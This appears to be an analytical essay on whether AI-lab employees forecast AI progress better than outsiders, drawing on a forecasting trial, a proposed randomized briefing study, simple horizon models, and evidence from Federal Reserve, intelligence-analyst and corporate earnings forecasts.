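The median forecast for the AI group in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models was 7%, and half of the forecasters gave a figure between 6% and 7.5%. The trial's result had led them to forecast far less than the 27% they first predicted for 2025. It changed their forecasts much less on a question less closely tied to laboratory work, the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, with 26 people lowering their estimate, 30 keeping it the same and 9 raising it.

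After the forecasters saw the trial, their estimates of outbreak risk also fell within a notably narrower range. This suggests that part of their earlier disagreement came from having different evidence rather than from deep differences in judgment.

The forecasters saw each other's answers as well as the results. People often move towards the middle of a group when they learn what others think, which narrows the range even if nobody has learned anything about biology. No group saw only the results or only the other forecasts. Twelve people had also dropped out, and if some of them held extreme views, the range would have narrowed without anyone changing their mind.

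Agreement also doesn't show that the new forecasts are more accurate. The follow-up forecasts concern events that have not yet happened, and one year's outcome can't distinguish a risk of 0.3% from one of 0.2%, so researchers would have to judge accuracy on other questions. A group can agree on a wrong answer. In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most experts and superforecasters thought that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Forecasters underestimated AI in that survey and overestimated it in the trial, so they might easily have drawn the wrong general lesson from the trial's results.

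The study is only a partial briefing test for lab insiders. It had no comparison group with earlier access, so it can't show how much of an insider's lead a briefing would remove.

### A study that could settle it

A decisive study would ask lab employees and outsiders the same questions and share what the employees know with a random selection of the outsiders. It would need employees of at least two labs, outside AI researchers with similar training and experience, and superforecasters.

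For each question, the lab it concerns would write a confidential dossier with its latest test scores, planned dates and relevant experimental results as of a fixed day. Each outsider would first forecast from public information. They would then receive the real dossier for a random half of the questions and a dummy dossier of the same length, compiled from public material, for the other half. After reading, they would forecast again without seeing anyone else's answers. The dummy dossiers are a control, because people may improve just by reading more and thinking about a question twice.

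For the removal test, employees could answer questions about the other lab without a dossier. A better test would use new hires, who could forecast just before they start work and again three months later, alongside people who have accepted a job at the same lab but have not yet started. Both groups would have similar expertise, but only the new hires would have gained access between the two forecasts.

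| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Outsiders with real dossiers and with dummies | What written private information is worth to the same people |
| Employees and fully briefed outside researchers | What employees have beyond the documents |
| Employees and outside researchers on the other lab's questions | What remains of the employees' advantage without most of their access |
| Outside researchers and superforecasters with the same dossier | What expertise adds to general forecasting skill |

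If briefed researchers predicted as well as the employees, the employees' advantage would come mainly from access. If a gap remained, it could reflect better judgment or unwritten knowledge, such as how reliable a particular manager's promises are. The questions about the other lab would help distinguish the two, because unwritten knowledge of one's own company is of little use in answering them.

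The study would need about 200 questions to detect the effect of a briefing with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level. This assumes that the briefing improves the Brier score by 0.03 on average, about as much as in the worked example, and that its effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.15. Estimating noise and information separately is also difficult. In simulations with 100 questions, Satopää and colleagues usually recovered the true values to within about 0.05, but in the worst cases the typical error approached 0.14, which is most of the gap in information between the invented insider and outsider.

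AI questions would probably require more than that, because they are less independent than the tournament's. A single strong model can settle a dozen benchmark questions at once. The organisers should therefore spread the questions over several labs, subjects and months, with resolution dates from a few weeks to several years away. They should score separately any question that an employee could help to decide, such as a launch date.

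The main obstacle is that labs would have to show their secrets to outsiders, who would have to promise not to repeat them or trade on them. An easier first attempt would be to use a language model, which a lab could run on its own computers. The model would forecast each question once with the dossier and once without, so the lab could do both the briefing test and the removal test on the same forecaster. If the model's training data ended before the date of the dossier, the lab could use old documents about events that have already happened and score the forecasts immediately. The results would show how much the documents help that model, though, and they might help a human expert more or less.

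## How the advantage changes with the forecast horizon

Suppose a lab employee learns that AI progress is 2.5 months ahead of what the public believes, a lead as long as the one in Buck Shlegeris's estimate. Outsiders are forecasting whether some milestone will arrive by a deadline, and the deadline falls on their median date, so they say 50%. If the possible arrival dates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of *s* months, the employee should say

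$$p = \Phi\left(\frac{2.5}{s}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

If *s* is 3 months, as it might be for a model already in testing, the employee's answer is 80%. If *s* is 60 months, as it might be for a milestone about a decade away, the answer is 52%. The outsiders answer 50% to both questions, so their expected Brier score is worse than the employee's by 0.089 on the first and 0.0003 on the second. The same news therefore improves the expected score about 320 times as much on the first question. News moves the probability most when the deadline is close to the median. If the outsiders had started at 10%, the employee would move only to 33% on the first question and 11% on the second.

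An insider's advantage from this kind of news fades as the forecast horizon lengthens, but other kinds of news can stay useful for much longer.

### A head start and a faster pace

An employee who is 2.5 months ahead knows more than outsiders about the current *level* of AI progress. An employee might instead know something about its *rate*, for example that progress will be 20% faster than outsiders expect. A milestone that outsiders expect in *T* months would then arrive in *T*/1.2 months, which is *T*/6 months early. The table compares the two kinds of knowledge, assuming that the outsiders' standard deviation is always half the expected wait.

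| Expected wait | Standard deviation | Employee who knows of a 2.5-month lead | Employee who knows progress will be 20% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months | 80% | 63% |
| 2 years | 12 months | 58% | 63% |
| 10 years | 60 months | 52% | 63% |

An insider's lead stays the same length as the forecast horizon grows, so it becomes smaller relative to the uncertainty. The gain from a faster rate of progress doesn't shrink in this way, because it grows in proportion to the horizon.

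A slightly more general model covers forecasts of a number, such as a score on a capability index. The score *h* periods from now equals today's level, plus *h* times the growth per period, plus a random shock in each period. Let *V* be the variance of the outsiders' error about the level, *V*g the variance of their error about the growth rate, and *σ*² the variance of the shock in each period. If these errors are independent, the outsiders' expected squared error is

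$$V + h^2V_g + h\sigma^2$$

An error about the growth rate repeats in every period, so after ten periods it is ten times as large and its square is a hundred times as large. Shocks partly cancel out, so their total variance grows only in proportion to *h*. An insider who knows both the level and the rate is left with only the shocks. Access therefore removes this share of the outsiders' squared error:

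$$\frac{V + h^2V_g}{V + h^2V_g + h\sigma^2}$$

The next table sets *V* and *σ*² to 1. The first column of results assumes everybody knows the growth rate, so the insider's only advantage is knowing the level. The second column assumes outsiders are unsure about a constant growth rate (*V*g = 0.01).

| Periods ahead | Only the level is uncertain | Steady but uncertain rate | Uncertain rate that also drifts |
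|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 17% | 20% | 19% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% | 13% |
| 20 | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| 40 | 2% | 30% | 6% |

With a steady rate, the insider's advantage is smallest at a horizon of ten periods, where *h* equals the square root of *V*/*V*g, and then grows again. The insider benefits mainly from knowing the level at shorter horizons and mainly from knowing the rate at longer ones.

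This recovery depends on the growth rate persisting. In the last column, the rate also changes after each period by a random amount, with a variance of 0.01, that even the insider can't foresee. The advantage then keeps shrinking as the horizon lengthens. With a tenth as much drift, it would stay between 16% and 22% at horizons from five to a hundred periods. So whether an insider has much of an advantage on long-range questions depends on how long today's rate of progress will last, which the insider may not know.

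The amount of error that access removes does not shrink as the horizon lengthens, even when its share of the total error does. An insider who knows only the level always removes *V*, which is a small share at long horizons because the total error is large.

Most of the private information at labs seems to be about the level rather than the rate. A hidden benchmark score is clearly about the level, and a new training method that needs a tenth of the computing power is a one-time jump in the level unless more such methods follow. The scaling exponent is about the rate, and in the earlier example knowing it was more useful for forecasting a thousandfold increase in compute than a tenfold one. Outsiders can measure past growth from published scores, so an insider's knowledge of the rate helps only where it gives a reason to expect that growth to speed up or slow down.

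### The Federal Reserve's forecasts

There are no scored forecasts by lab insiders, so the best-measured parallel is the US central bank, the Federal Reserve. Its staff forecast inflation and economic growth before each meeting on interest rates, in a document long known as the Greenbook. The Fed publishes these forecasts after five years, so economists can compare them with private forecasts made at the same time. Like staff at an AI lab, the Fed's economists have private information and work for an institution that partly controls what they are forecasting.

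Christina and David Romer published the best-known comparison of Fed and private forecasts in 2000, using forecasts up to 1991, and found the Fed's better on both inflation and output. According to *Revisiting the Greenbook's Relative Forecasting Performance* (Hubert, 2014), the best combination of the two sets gave the Fed's forecasts a weight close to one and the private forecasts almost none, so someone who had the Fed's forecast would have gained almost nothing by also reading the private ones.

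D'Agostino and Whelan (2008), in *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation*, extended the comparison to 2001 and split it at the end of 1991. For private forecasts, they used the median of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of analysts. They reported each group's mean squared error relative to a simple benchmark's. The ratios below divide the Fed's figure by the survey's, so a ratio under 1 means the Fed was more accurate.

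| Quarters ahead | Inflation, 1974–91 | Inflation, 1992–2001 | Output growth, 1974–91 | Output growth, 1992–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 1.06 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 1.22 |

The Fed's record on output was mixed before 1992 and mostly worse than the survey's afterwards. Its forecasts of growth two or more quarters ahead were less accurate than even the average growth rate to date. Access to the central bank's internal discussions evidently did little to help predict the whole economy.

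The inflation results are harder to interpret. D'Agostino and Whelan concluded that after 1991 the Fed kept its advantage only at very short horizons, but their error ratios at four quarters barely changed (0.61 and 0.64). They based their conclusion on a second test, a regression of actual inflation on both the Fed's forecast and the private one. If the Fed's forecast adds information to the private one, its coefficient should be clearly different from zero. Four quarters ahead, that coefficient fell from 1.57 in the earlier period to a statistically insignificant 0.28 in the later one. For the current quarter, it remained strong at 0.71.

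Hubert reached nearly the opposite conclusion from similar data, finding that the Fed's advantage on inflation grew with the horizon. Over the whole period from late 1974 to 2001, the Fed's mean squared error on inflation was 0.93 against the survey's 1.25 one quarter ahead, and 1.52 against 2.47 four quarters ahead. On output, the Fed and the survey did not differ significantly at either horizon.

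The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. For 1992–2001 alone, Hubert also found no significant coefficient on the Fed's forecast in the regression. But the Fed's squared error four quarters ahead was still much smaller than the survey's, 0.64 against 1.09. The difference in squared error was statistically significant four quarters ahead but not one quarter ahead.

A forecaster can have smaller errors and still add no information in the regression, because the regression corrects for constant errors. If private forecasters predict 3% inflation every quarter while actual inflation stays near 2%, their errors are large, but anyone can fix their forecasts by subtracting one point. Over the full sample, private forecasters overestimated inflation by an average of 0.48 percentage points and the Fed by 0.28. This difference accounts for about 30% of the gap in squared error across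 all horizons. Inflation was also very stable in the 1990s, which gave a better forecaster little chance to show an advantage, so the regression could easily have missed a real one.

The Fed probably kept some advantage in forecasting inflation a year ahead in the 1990s, but a much smaller one. The gap between the Fed's and private forecasters' mean squared errors at four quarters fell from about 1.6 to 0.4 between D'Agostino and Whelan's two periods. The ratio of their errors hardly changed because everyone's errors shrank. The size of the advantage also depends on the price index being forecast. The figures so far cover the prices of everything the economy produces. For consumer prices, which private forecasters may follow more closely, Hubert found that the Fed's squared error was only 8% lower a year ahead.

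### A three-month handicap

Hubert also came close to measuring the Fed's lead in months by comparing the private forecasts with Fed forecasts of the same inflation figure made one quarter earlier. The private forecasters therefore had about three more months of news.

One quarter ahead, giving the private forecasters three more months of public news removed most of the Fed's advantage. Measured against fully revised data, the best combination of the two forecasts gave the Fed's older forecast a coefficient of 0.48 and the newer private one 0.60. Four quarters ahead, the Fed's coefficient was 0.97 and the private one 0.07. The Fed staff's knowledge or understanding therefore helped forecasts of year-ahead inflation more than three extra months of public news did.

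The model with an uncertain rate predicts this, since someone who knows only the current level loses that advantage as soon as outsiders catch up. The result covers only 90 quarters, mostly before 1992, because the Fed did not always forecast five quarters ahead. It doesn't show whether the staff had better facts or better judgment.

### Why the Fed did better

The Romers attributed the Fed's advantage to its large forecasting staff, which includes specialists who follow narrow parts of the economy and notice, for example, that a state has changed its sales tax or that carmakers are offering rebates. This is mostly expertise and effort applied to public facts, and it should help most with the current quarter. D'Agostino and Whelan argue that if staff size were the whole explanation, the Fed should not have lost its longer-range advantage while keeping its short-range one. (They disclose in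 a 2007 draft of the paper that one of them used to work on the Fed's price forecasts.) Their argument is weaker if the Fed kept part of its longer-range advantage, as the squared errors suggest.

Another possibility is that the staff had a better idea of what the Fed would do. *Reconsidering the Fed's Inflation Forecasting Advantage* (Guisinger, McCracken and Owyang, 2023) tested this with a different private survey, the Blue Chip, and with prices from the futures market, where traders bet on later interest rates. It grouped periods by whether the traders' expectations and the Fed's assumptions about interest rates proved right. When only the Fed was right, private forecasts added nothing to the Fed's from two quarters ahead onwards. When both were right or both were wrong, private forecasts did add something at most horizons.

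They also found a hump in the Fed's advantage before 1994. The Fed's forecasts made the private ones redundant between one and five quarters ahead, but not for the current quarter and not at six or seven quarters. Interest rates take time to affect prices, so knowing next month's decision says little about this quarter's inflation. Far enough ahead, new shocks outweigh it. (The samples at the longest horizons are small, with only 26 forecasts at seven quarters.)

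Knowledge of future policy explained about 20% to 30% of the gap in squared error for future quarters. The rest reflects forecasting ability or remains unexplained. The policy knowledge is also slightly odd, because the Fed's staff base their forecasts on an assumed path for interest rates that is not meant to predict policymakers' decisions.

Hubert mentions a third source, the Fed's confidential ratings of the health of individual banks. In papers from 1998 and 2003, Peek, Rosengren and Tootell found that these ratings significantly improved private forecasts of inflation and unemployment, even a year after the Fed had gathered them. This resembles the briefing test, except that a statistical model replaces the person reading the documents. The ratings are hard private facts, and they stayed useful that long because trouble at a bank spreads slowly to its borrowers.

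If private information explains part of the advantage, openness should reduce it. The Fed began announcing its interest rate decisions in February 1994, and later added statements about the economy and its own intentions. By then it had also convinced most people that it would keep inflation low. Before the 1990s, Fed staff may have known better than the public how much inflation policymakers would tolerate, which would have helped them more in forecasting next year's inflation than this month's. In the model's terms, the staff had something close to private knowledge of the rate, which the public gradually acquired.

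Hoesch, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2019), in *Has the Information Channel of Monetary Policy Disappeared?*, tracked the Fed's information advantage over the Blue Chip survey from 1984 to 2015, using moving windows of 60 Fed meetings (about seven and a half years). Until the early 2000s, the Fed's inflation and growth forecasts for the current and next quarter contained information missing from the survey, but this advantage then faded. For inflation and growth two to four quarters ahead, the Fed had an advantage only sporadically. It kept its advantage throughout the period in forecasting the current quarter's unemployment and interest rates.

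They link the decline to better communication because one of the breaks in the inflation results falls around 2003, when the Fed began to give guidance about future interest rates. The timing is suggestive but imprecise. For forecasts two to four quarters ahead, their best estimate of the break is March 2003, with a 90% confidence interval from November 1995 to August 2008. The Fed changed its communications several times during that interval, so almost any break would have fallen near one of the changes. Inflation had also become harder for anyone to predict.

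The Fed evidence suggests that slow-acting facts, such as bank ratings or planned policy, can help insiders more at a year than at a month, so it doesn't support a rule that insiders have an advantage only on questions that settle soon. It also suggests that an institution can give away much of its insiders' advantage by explaining itself. None of these studies covers forecasts more than seven quarters ahead, so they are no guide to ten-year forecasts.

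### The last sixty days before an answer

Satopää and colleagues used the BIN model to analyse how the sources of accuracy in the tournament data changed as questions neared resolution. They repeated the analysis for each of the 60 days before the answers became known. All the forecasters worked from public information, so the changes reflect skill, effort and cooperation rather than access to private information.

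One study compared trained people working in teams with trained people working alone. Lower noise accounted for almost half of the teams' advantage throughout the forecasting period. Sixty days before the deadline, much of the rest came from lower bias, meaning the teams were less inclined to overestimate the chance of change. Closer to the deadline, more of the advantage came from information and less from lower bias. News accumulates as a deadline approaches, and people who share what they find can use more of it.

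The superforecasters' advantage over ordinary trained teams followed a similar pattern. Two months before the deadline, they had less noise and less bias, but not much more information. They gained an information advantage only as the deadline approached. In the last ten days or so, they became slightly more biased than the ordinary teams because they began to underestimate the chance of change. Satopää and colleagues suspect that some of them, trying to win the competition, gave probabilities close to zero even though a surprise was still possible.

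OpenAI employees' forecasts of a launch could contain much more information than outsiders' in the final two weeks even if the employees didn't know the date. They might just be following the public clues closely and discussing them with colleagues, roughly as the tournament teams did.

The total gap between stronger and weaker groups also narrowed as the deadline approached, because the answer was becoming obvious to everyone. Insiders' advantage should likewise shrink once their information leaks or the lab announces it. The simple model omits this effect because it assumes outsiders stay ignorant of the level until the end. An insider's actual advantage on a launch question may be largest a few weeks before the announcement and disappear on the day.

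### Questions about AI at three months, two years and ten years

The earlier question was whether a lab will release a model scoring above 80% on some benchmark. At a horizon of three months, knowledge of the level is most useful, because the model probably already exists and few shocks can occur before the deadline. Scaling laws matter little, because insiders can probably test the model instead of extrapolating to it.

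Today's scores and launch dates have lost most of their value for forecasts two years ahead. For a question such as whether any lab will train a model with 50 times the compute of today's largest, the most useful private information is about chip orders and data centre contracts. These have little effect on next month's models but a large effect on the following year's. The Fed's knowledge of future interest rates is useful at longer range for the same reason. Results from unpublished experiments are probably more valuable for predicting what such a model will be able to do. Someone who knew at the end of 2023 that OpenAI's early reasoning work was succeeding had a good reason to expect faster progress in mathematics over the next two years. A list of upcoming releases would not have given them that reason.

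Plans have time to fail over two years, so an insider should treat a signed chip order as better evidence than a research roadmap, and a completed experiment as better evidence than a promising one.

One ten-year question is whether AI systems will do most AI research without human help by 2036. Launch dates and benchmark scores are almost worthless for forecasting this, as the move from 50% to 52% in the opening example shows. Only private knowledge about the rate of progress could help much, such as unpublished evidence that current methods are about to stop improving or that AI is already speeding up the lab's own research. This knowledge helps only if the pattern lasts, and over ten years methods could change several times, as could laws, chip supply and what customers will pay for. If an employee still forecasts such a question better than most people, the reason is probably expertise.

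Outsiders can also wait for a lab's private information to become public. If that usually happens within 2.5 months, waiting would use up most of the time on a three-month question but only about 2% on a ten-year question. A government planning for the 2030s therefore loses little by waiting for labs to publish their latest scores. It has more reason to seek private information that labs may not publish for years, such as the results of failed experiments and measurements of how much AI speeds up the labs' own research.

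## Insiders against outsiders in intelligence, business and company prediction markets

The Federal Reserve's economists had private information and usually forecast inflation better than outsiders did. A better-known claim suggests that outsiders did better than intelligence analysts. In November 2013, David Ignatius wrote in the Washington Post that the top forecasters in IARPA's tournament had done about 30% better than the average for US intelligence analysts, who could read intercepted messages and other secret data.

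If Ignatius was right, either secret information adds little to forecasts of world events or the people who have it use it badly. The evidence for his claim is much weaker than its fame suggests.

### The 30% claim

People who compare intelligence analysts with outsiders usually cite an unpublished study by Seth Goldstein, who managed IARPA's tournament programme, and his colleagues. It compared two sets of forecasts on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. One set came from the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, a play-money market on a classified network where only US intelligence analysts could trade. The other came from the Good Judgment Project's volunteers, who had only public information. The analysts' market had an average Brier score of about 0.23, and the project's best method scored about 0.15 (lower is better). Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who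 work at Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, put the difference at 34.7%.

Ignatius is very unlikely to have relied on these results, because fewer than a fifth of the questions had closed when his column appeared. It is still unclear which figures he saw. The claim nevertheless came to be made about superforecasters, and *Superforecasters* (Karvetski, 2021), a Good Judgment white paper, repeated that they had an advantage of over 30%.

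The winning method drew on thousands of ordinary volunteers as well as a few dozen superforecasters. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), the fullest review of the evidence, initially described the method as using only superforecasters and was corrected after a reader objected.

The two sides also combined their forecasts differently. The project's method, called All Surveys Logit, took recent forecasts from selected volunteers and gave more weight to volunteers with accurate records, relevant expertise and promising results on psychological tests. It then pushed the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%, which is called *extremizing*. This can help because forecasters often hold different pieces of evidence. If ten people each have a separate reason to say 70%, their combined evidence supports a higher figure, but their average is still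 70%. Extremizing by doubling the logarithm of the odds, for instance, would raise that average to 84%.

The analysts' forecasts were not treated this way. In a market, the people who bet most have the most influence on the price, so confidence affects the price more than past accuracy does. Goldstein's team also chose All Surveys Logit after seeing how about twenty methods had performed, which could make it look more accurate than it is, although several others came within 2% of its accuracy.

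The Good Judgment Project ran its own prediction market, which allows a fairer comparison with the analysts. The outsiders in that market were 10% more accurate than the analysts, but the difference was not statistically significant, according to IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023). Two members of Arb, the consultancy behind the review, wrote the IFP piece.

| How the outsiders' forecasts were combined | Accuracy compared with the analysts' market |
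|---|---|
| Best algorithm | about 35% better |
| Prediction market | about 10% better, not statistically significant |
| Average | notably worse |

Roughly the same pool of volunteers therefore won clearly, tied or lost, depending on what the researchers did with their answers. Technicalities and colleagues infer that the analysts would have closed much of the 35% gap if someone had applied the same algorithm to their forecasts. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

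*Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) found that elite crowds did better than ordinary ones, and that this gap was substantially larger than the one between markets and polls. Switching the analysts from a market to a poll might therefore not have helped much by itself. But All Surveys Logit also gave the most accurate volunteers more influence, which is partly a way of building an elite crowd, and the agencies could have done the same with their analysts.

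Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler try to defend a version of the original claim with data from the following year, when the project ran a market only for superforecasters. That market and All Surveys Logit did not differ significantly in accuracy, and All Surveys Logit had beaten the analysts by 34.7%. These results only suggest that a superforecaster market would have beaten the analysts too, because the two comparisons come from different years and questions, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the market and All Surveys Logit were equally accurate.

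They also mention that Good Judgment was 35% to 72% more accurate than the four other academic and industry teams in the tournament, which were also outsiders. Recruitment, training and mathematics can evidently produce a 35% gap when neither side has secret information.

### What is left for secret information

The near-tie between the two markets has at least two possible explanations. Secret information may have been almost useless for these questions, or it may have been useful but offset by the volunteers' better judgment. The second explanation resembles the BIN example, in which the hypothetical insider knew more than the outsider but still lost because of noise. A briefing test or a removal test could help distinguish the two explanations, but the study included neither.

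The analysts may also have been capable of better forecasts than they made in the market. They chose which questions to answer, and nobody knows how often they stayed within their own fields. A specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the price of the rouble. The analysts may also have trusted secret material too much, as people often do. The volunteers received gift cards worth $150 for a year's forecasting, which could have encouraged them to try harder.

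Secret intelligence was clearly useful before Russia's invasion of Ukraine. From early December 2021, US intelligence described the risk of an invasion as "notable" and later as "very high". Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did not put the probability above 50% until mid-February, according to IFP. The outsiders were probably weeks behind, but the exact lead is hard to date because "notable" isn't a number. This is one case, and people remember it because the analysts were right. But secrets should help most in cases like this, where a few people make the decision and satellites and intercepts can pick up the preparations.

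Forecasting a lab's launch plans is more like forecasting the invasion than answering a typical tournament question. The lab employee is also better placed than the intelligence analyst, because the employee may have read the plan, while the analyst has to infer from fragments what a foreign government is trying to hide. The 30% claim is therefore a poor reason to doubt an OpenAI employee's forecast about OpenAI's next release. It is more relevant to the employee's forecasts about Google, Congress or the economy, where the employee also has to work from fragments and may have little practice at it.

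Forecasting practice seems to help people who already know the subject. IFP describes a project by the forecasting company Hypermind in which experts and experienced forecasters answered 217 questions about infectious diseases. The experienced forecasters were only 3% better than the average expert, and the most accurate people were experts who also had forecasting experience. All the experts had volunteered, so they may have been better at forecasting than experts in general.

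### Classified reports and the people who read them

Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared two ways of using insiders' knowledge, intelligence reports and the analysts' prediction market. They took 99 forecasts from 41 reports, each the agreed view of several specialists, and posted the same questions on the market. Because the reports used phrases such as "moderate confidence" instead of numbers, five experienced analysts who had not written the reports estimated the probability that each forecast implied.

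Stastny and Lehner concluded that the market was more accurate than the reports. The market's probabilities missed the truth by 30 percentage points on average, compared with 42 for the probabilities that the readers took from the reports. Market traders had more recent news, but the market was still more accurate when the readers adjusted their estimates for later events.

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, objected that the study had mostly measured the five readers. Before opening a report, each reader had given a personal forecast on the same question, and Mandel thought it implausible that they could then put it out of their minds. His reanalysis gives these average Brier scores:

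| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Analysts' market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own view, before the report | 0.194 |
| Readers' estimate of what the report implied | 0.252 |
| The same, adjusted for later events | 0.238 |
| Readers' own view, after the report | 0.150 |

The readers working alone were about as accurate as the market, so Mandel saw no sign that the crowd had improved accuracy. The readers' own forecasts had a correlation of 0.52 with the probabilities they took from the reports. Readers whose own forecasts were more accurate also took more accurate probabilities from the reports (a correlation of 0.98), but five people are very few for a correlation.

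Stastny and Lehner replied that two honest estimates of the same event should be correlated anyway, because both depend on how likely the event is. They checked this by comparing one reader's own forecasts with the probabilities other readers inferred from the reports. The correlation averaged 0.26, compared with 0.43 when both came from the same reader. The difference between the squares of the two correlations suggests that readers' own opinions explain about 12% of the variation in the probabilities they inferred.

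The reply weakens Mandel's strongest claim but doesn't establish how accurate the reports were. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, readers of the same report differed by at least 50 percentage points on the probability it implied. Outsiders have the same difficulty interpreting a lab executive who says that powerful AI is "likely soon", and they have less context than a professional analyst reading a colleague's report.

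The last line of the table is a little like a briefing test, because it compares the readers' own scores before and after they read the reports. Their scores improved from 0.194 to 0.150. But the readers already worked in intelligence and had other secret sources. By then they had also thought about each question several times and been asked to consider recent news, and no comparison group reconsidered the questions without a report. Stastny and Lehner counted 113 individual forecasts that improved and 91 that got worse, a difference that could easily be chance.

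In 37 cases, readers moved their forecast away from the probability they thought the report implied. One started at 60%, thought the report implied 75%, and ended at 25%. Of these changes, 32 improved the forecast. Perhaps the readers found useful facts in the reports and drew better conclusions from them than the authors had. But both the reports and the market overestimated how often events would happen, so some readers may have improved just by lowering their forecasts.

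If the first explanation is right, an outsider might learn more from a lab's test results than from a manager's summary of what they mean. The study can't show this for AI, but it gives a government that can demand documents a reason to ask for the underlying evidence as well as the company's forecast.

### Company managers and stock analysts

Business allows a cleaner comparison, because managers and outside stock analysts forecast the same company's earnings per share, and the company later publishes the actual figure. Managers see orders, costs and internal plans before analysts do, so one might expect their forecasts to be more accurate nearly every time.

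*Do Managers Always Know Better?* (Hutton, Lee and Shu, 2012) compared managers' forecasts of their companies' annual earnings with those of outside analysts and found that managers were not always more accurate. Managers did better when a company had unusually large inventories, had spare capacity or was losing money. In these situations, earnings depend heavily on what managers do next. They can discount unsold goods, close a factory or write off a loss, and outsiders have trouble guessing which they will choose.

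Analysts were more accurate than company insiders when a company's earnings moved with broad economic factors such as national output or energy costs. Neither group had a clear advantage when earnings mostly followed the company's industry, which is a little surprising because many analysts specialise in an industry and watch several competitors at once.

The pattern fits the Fed, whose staff predicted inflation better than overall growth. It should also apply fairly well to AI labs, where a manager's advantage in predicting the company's own prices and release dates may not extend to electricity costs or interest rates.

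The industry result applies less well to AI labs. A manufacturer may be one of hundreds in its industry, but only a handful of companies are competing to build the best AI model. An employee of the leading lab may therefore know much of the answer to a question about the whole industry. That advantage shrinks if several labs have models that are about equally good, since any of them could set the next record.

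### Forecasts several years ahead

Managers sometimes also forecast earnings growth over the next three to five years. In a preliminary working paper, *Managers’ Forecasts of Long-Term Growth in Earnings*, Koo and Yeung studied such forecasts by US companies from 2001 to 2009. They read 4,730 press releases that forecast the coming year's earnings, and 748 of these also predicted longer-term growth in some financial measure, most often earnings per share. They then compared the long-term earnings growth forecasts with actual growth over the next four years.

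Managers forecast average earnings growth of 15% a year, but actual growth averaged 3%. Over four years, 15% annual growth would raise earnings by about 75%, while 3% would raise them by only about 13%. The managers appear to have relied too much on their companies' past growth, which usually slows.

The forecasts still contained some information. Koo and Yeung call a forecast good news if it is above what stock analysts expect and bad news if it is below. Suppose analysts expect 12% growth and a manager predicts 9%. If growth turns out to be 4%, the manager was too optimistic but still moved expectations in the right direction. Bad-news forecasts generally helped predict growth even after accounting for analysts' expectations, while good-news forecasts on average added nothing.

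This makes sense given managers' incentives. A high growth forecast can raise the share price, and investors can't check it for years. By then the manager may have left, or the economy may have changed enough to provide an excuse. A forecast of slow growth is likely to hurt the share price and suggest that the company can't fix the problem soon, so few managers would make one without good evidence.

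Investors nevertheless responded to the good news and showed no significant reaction to the bad. Share prices began to correct only about two years later, when the promised growth had not appeared. Stock analysts did better, giving more weight to bad news than to good, but they still gave the bad news too little weight.

Managers' forecasts of current-year earnings, by contrast, tend to be slightly too low, because managers like to set a target the company can beat and an exaggeration would soon be obvious from the actual results. So a company's accuracy about this year's earnings doesn't indicate the direction or size of its error about the next four years.

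An AI executive's forecast of what models will do in five or ten years is similarly hard to check, and a high forecast can help raise money. Bad news from a lab is harder to identify. An admission that progress has slowed would probably hurt fundraising, so it resembles a manager's low growth forecast. A warning that the lab's next model could be dangerous might bring regulation and frighten customers, but it is also a sign to investors that the model is powerful, so the finding on bad news doesn't easily apply to it.

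### What staff know and managers don't

These studies assume that a company's management knows whatever the company knows. Huang, Li and Markov (2018) tested this assumption in *The Information Asymmetry between Management and Rank-and-File Employees*, using reviews from Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers anonymously. Glassdoor asks employees whether business at their company will get better, stay the same or get worse over the next six months. The paper used 153,227 of these predictions and 11,686 annual earnings forecasts that managers at 994 companies issued between 2012 and 2017.

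They coded the answers as +1, 0 and −1 and averaged the ones current employees gave in the 30 days before each management forecast. They then checked whether this average predicted the forecast's error, which it should not do if managers already knew everything their staff knew.

Earnings were more likely to exceed management's forecast when employees were more optimistic. When employee optimism was one standard deviation higher, earnings per share were higher relative to the forecast by 0.05% of the share price, about half the average forecast error. For a $100 share, that is 5 cents, compared with an average error of 10 cents. This comparison makes the effect look larger than it is, because forecasts that were too high and too low partly cancel out in the average. The typical miss, ignoring its direction, must be at least 10 cents and is probably larger.

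Huang and colleagues tested whether managers knew what staff thought and deliberately left it out of their forecasts. They first looked at companies whose managers had strong reasons to announce good news, such as needing to raise money or selling their own shares. Even these managers' forecasts didn't reflect employees' optimism. Chief executives and finance chiefs also didn't buy more of their companies' shares when staff were optimistic, though they would be expected to if they knew good results were coming. This second test is weaker, since executives may avoid such purchases for legal reasons.

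The study shows that employees' opinions contain information missing from management's forecasts, so combining the two should be more accurate than relying on management alone. It doesn't show that employees forecast better than managers. The missing information may be private, such as a salesperson's knowledge that customers are about to renew, or it may be public information that managers overlooked. Also, people who post on Glassdoor are not a random sample of staff.

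The gap was smaller at companies whose chief executive was a founder or had been there a long time, and at those where staff were happier with senior management or held more stock options. It was larger at decentralised companies and at those whose chief executive attended many investor conferences, perhaps because a chief executive who spends time talking to investors has less time to find out what is happening inside the company.

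Some of these findings suggest that AI labs should have small gaps, because Sam Altman and Dario Amodei co-founded the companies they run and many of their employees own shares. Others suggest large gaps, because both men spend much of their time with investors and governments, and labs limit which employees can see some research. The Glassdoor result also concerns earnings over a few months, and sales staff and shop managers can contribute useful details about those. It may not apply well to a training run that only a small team understands.

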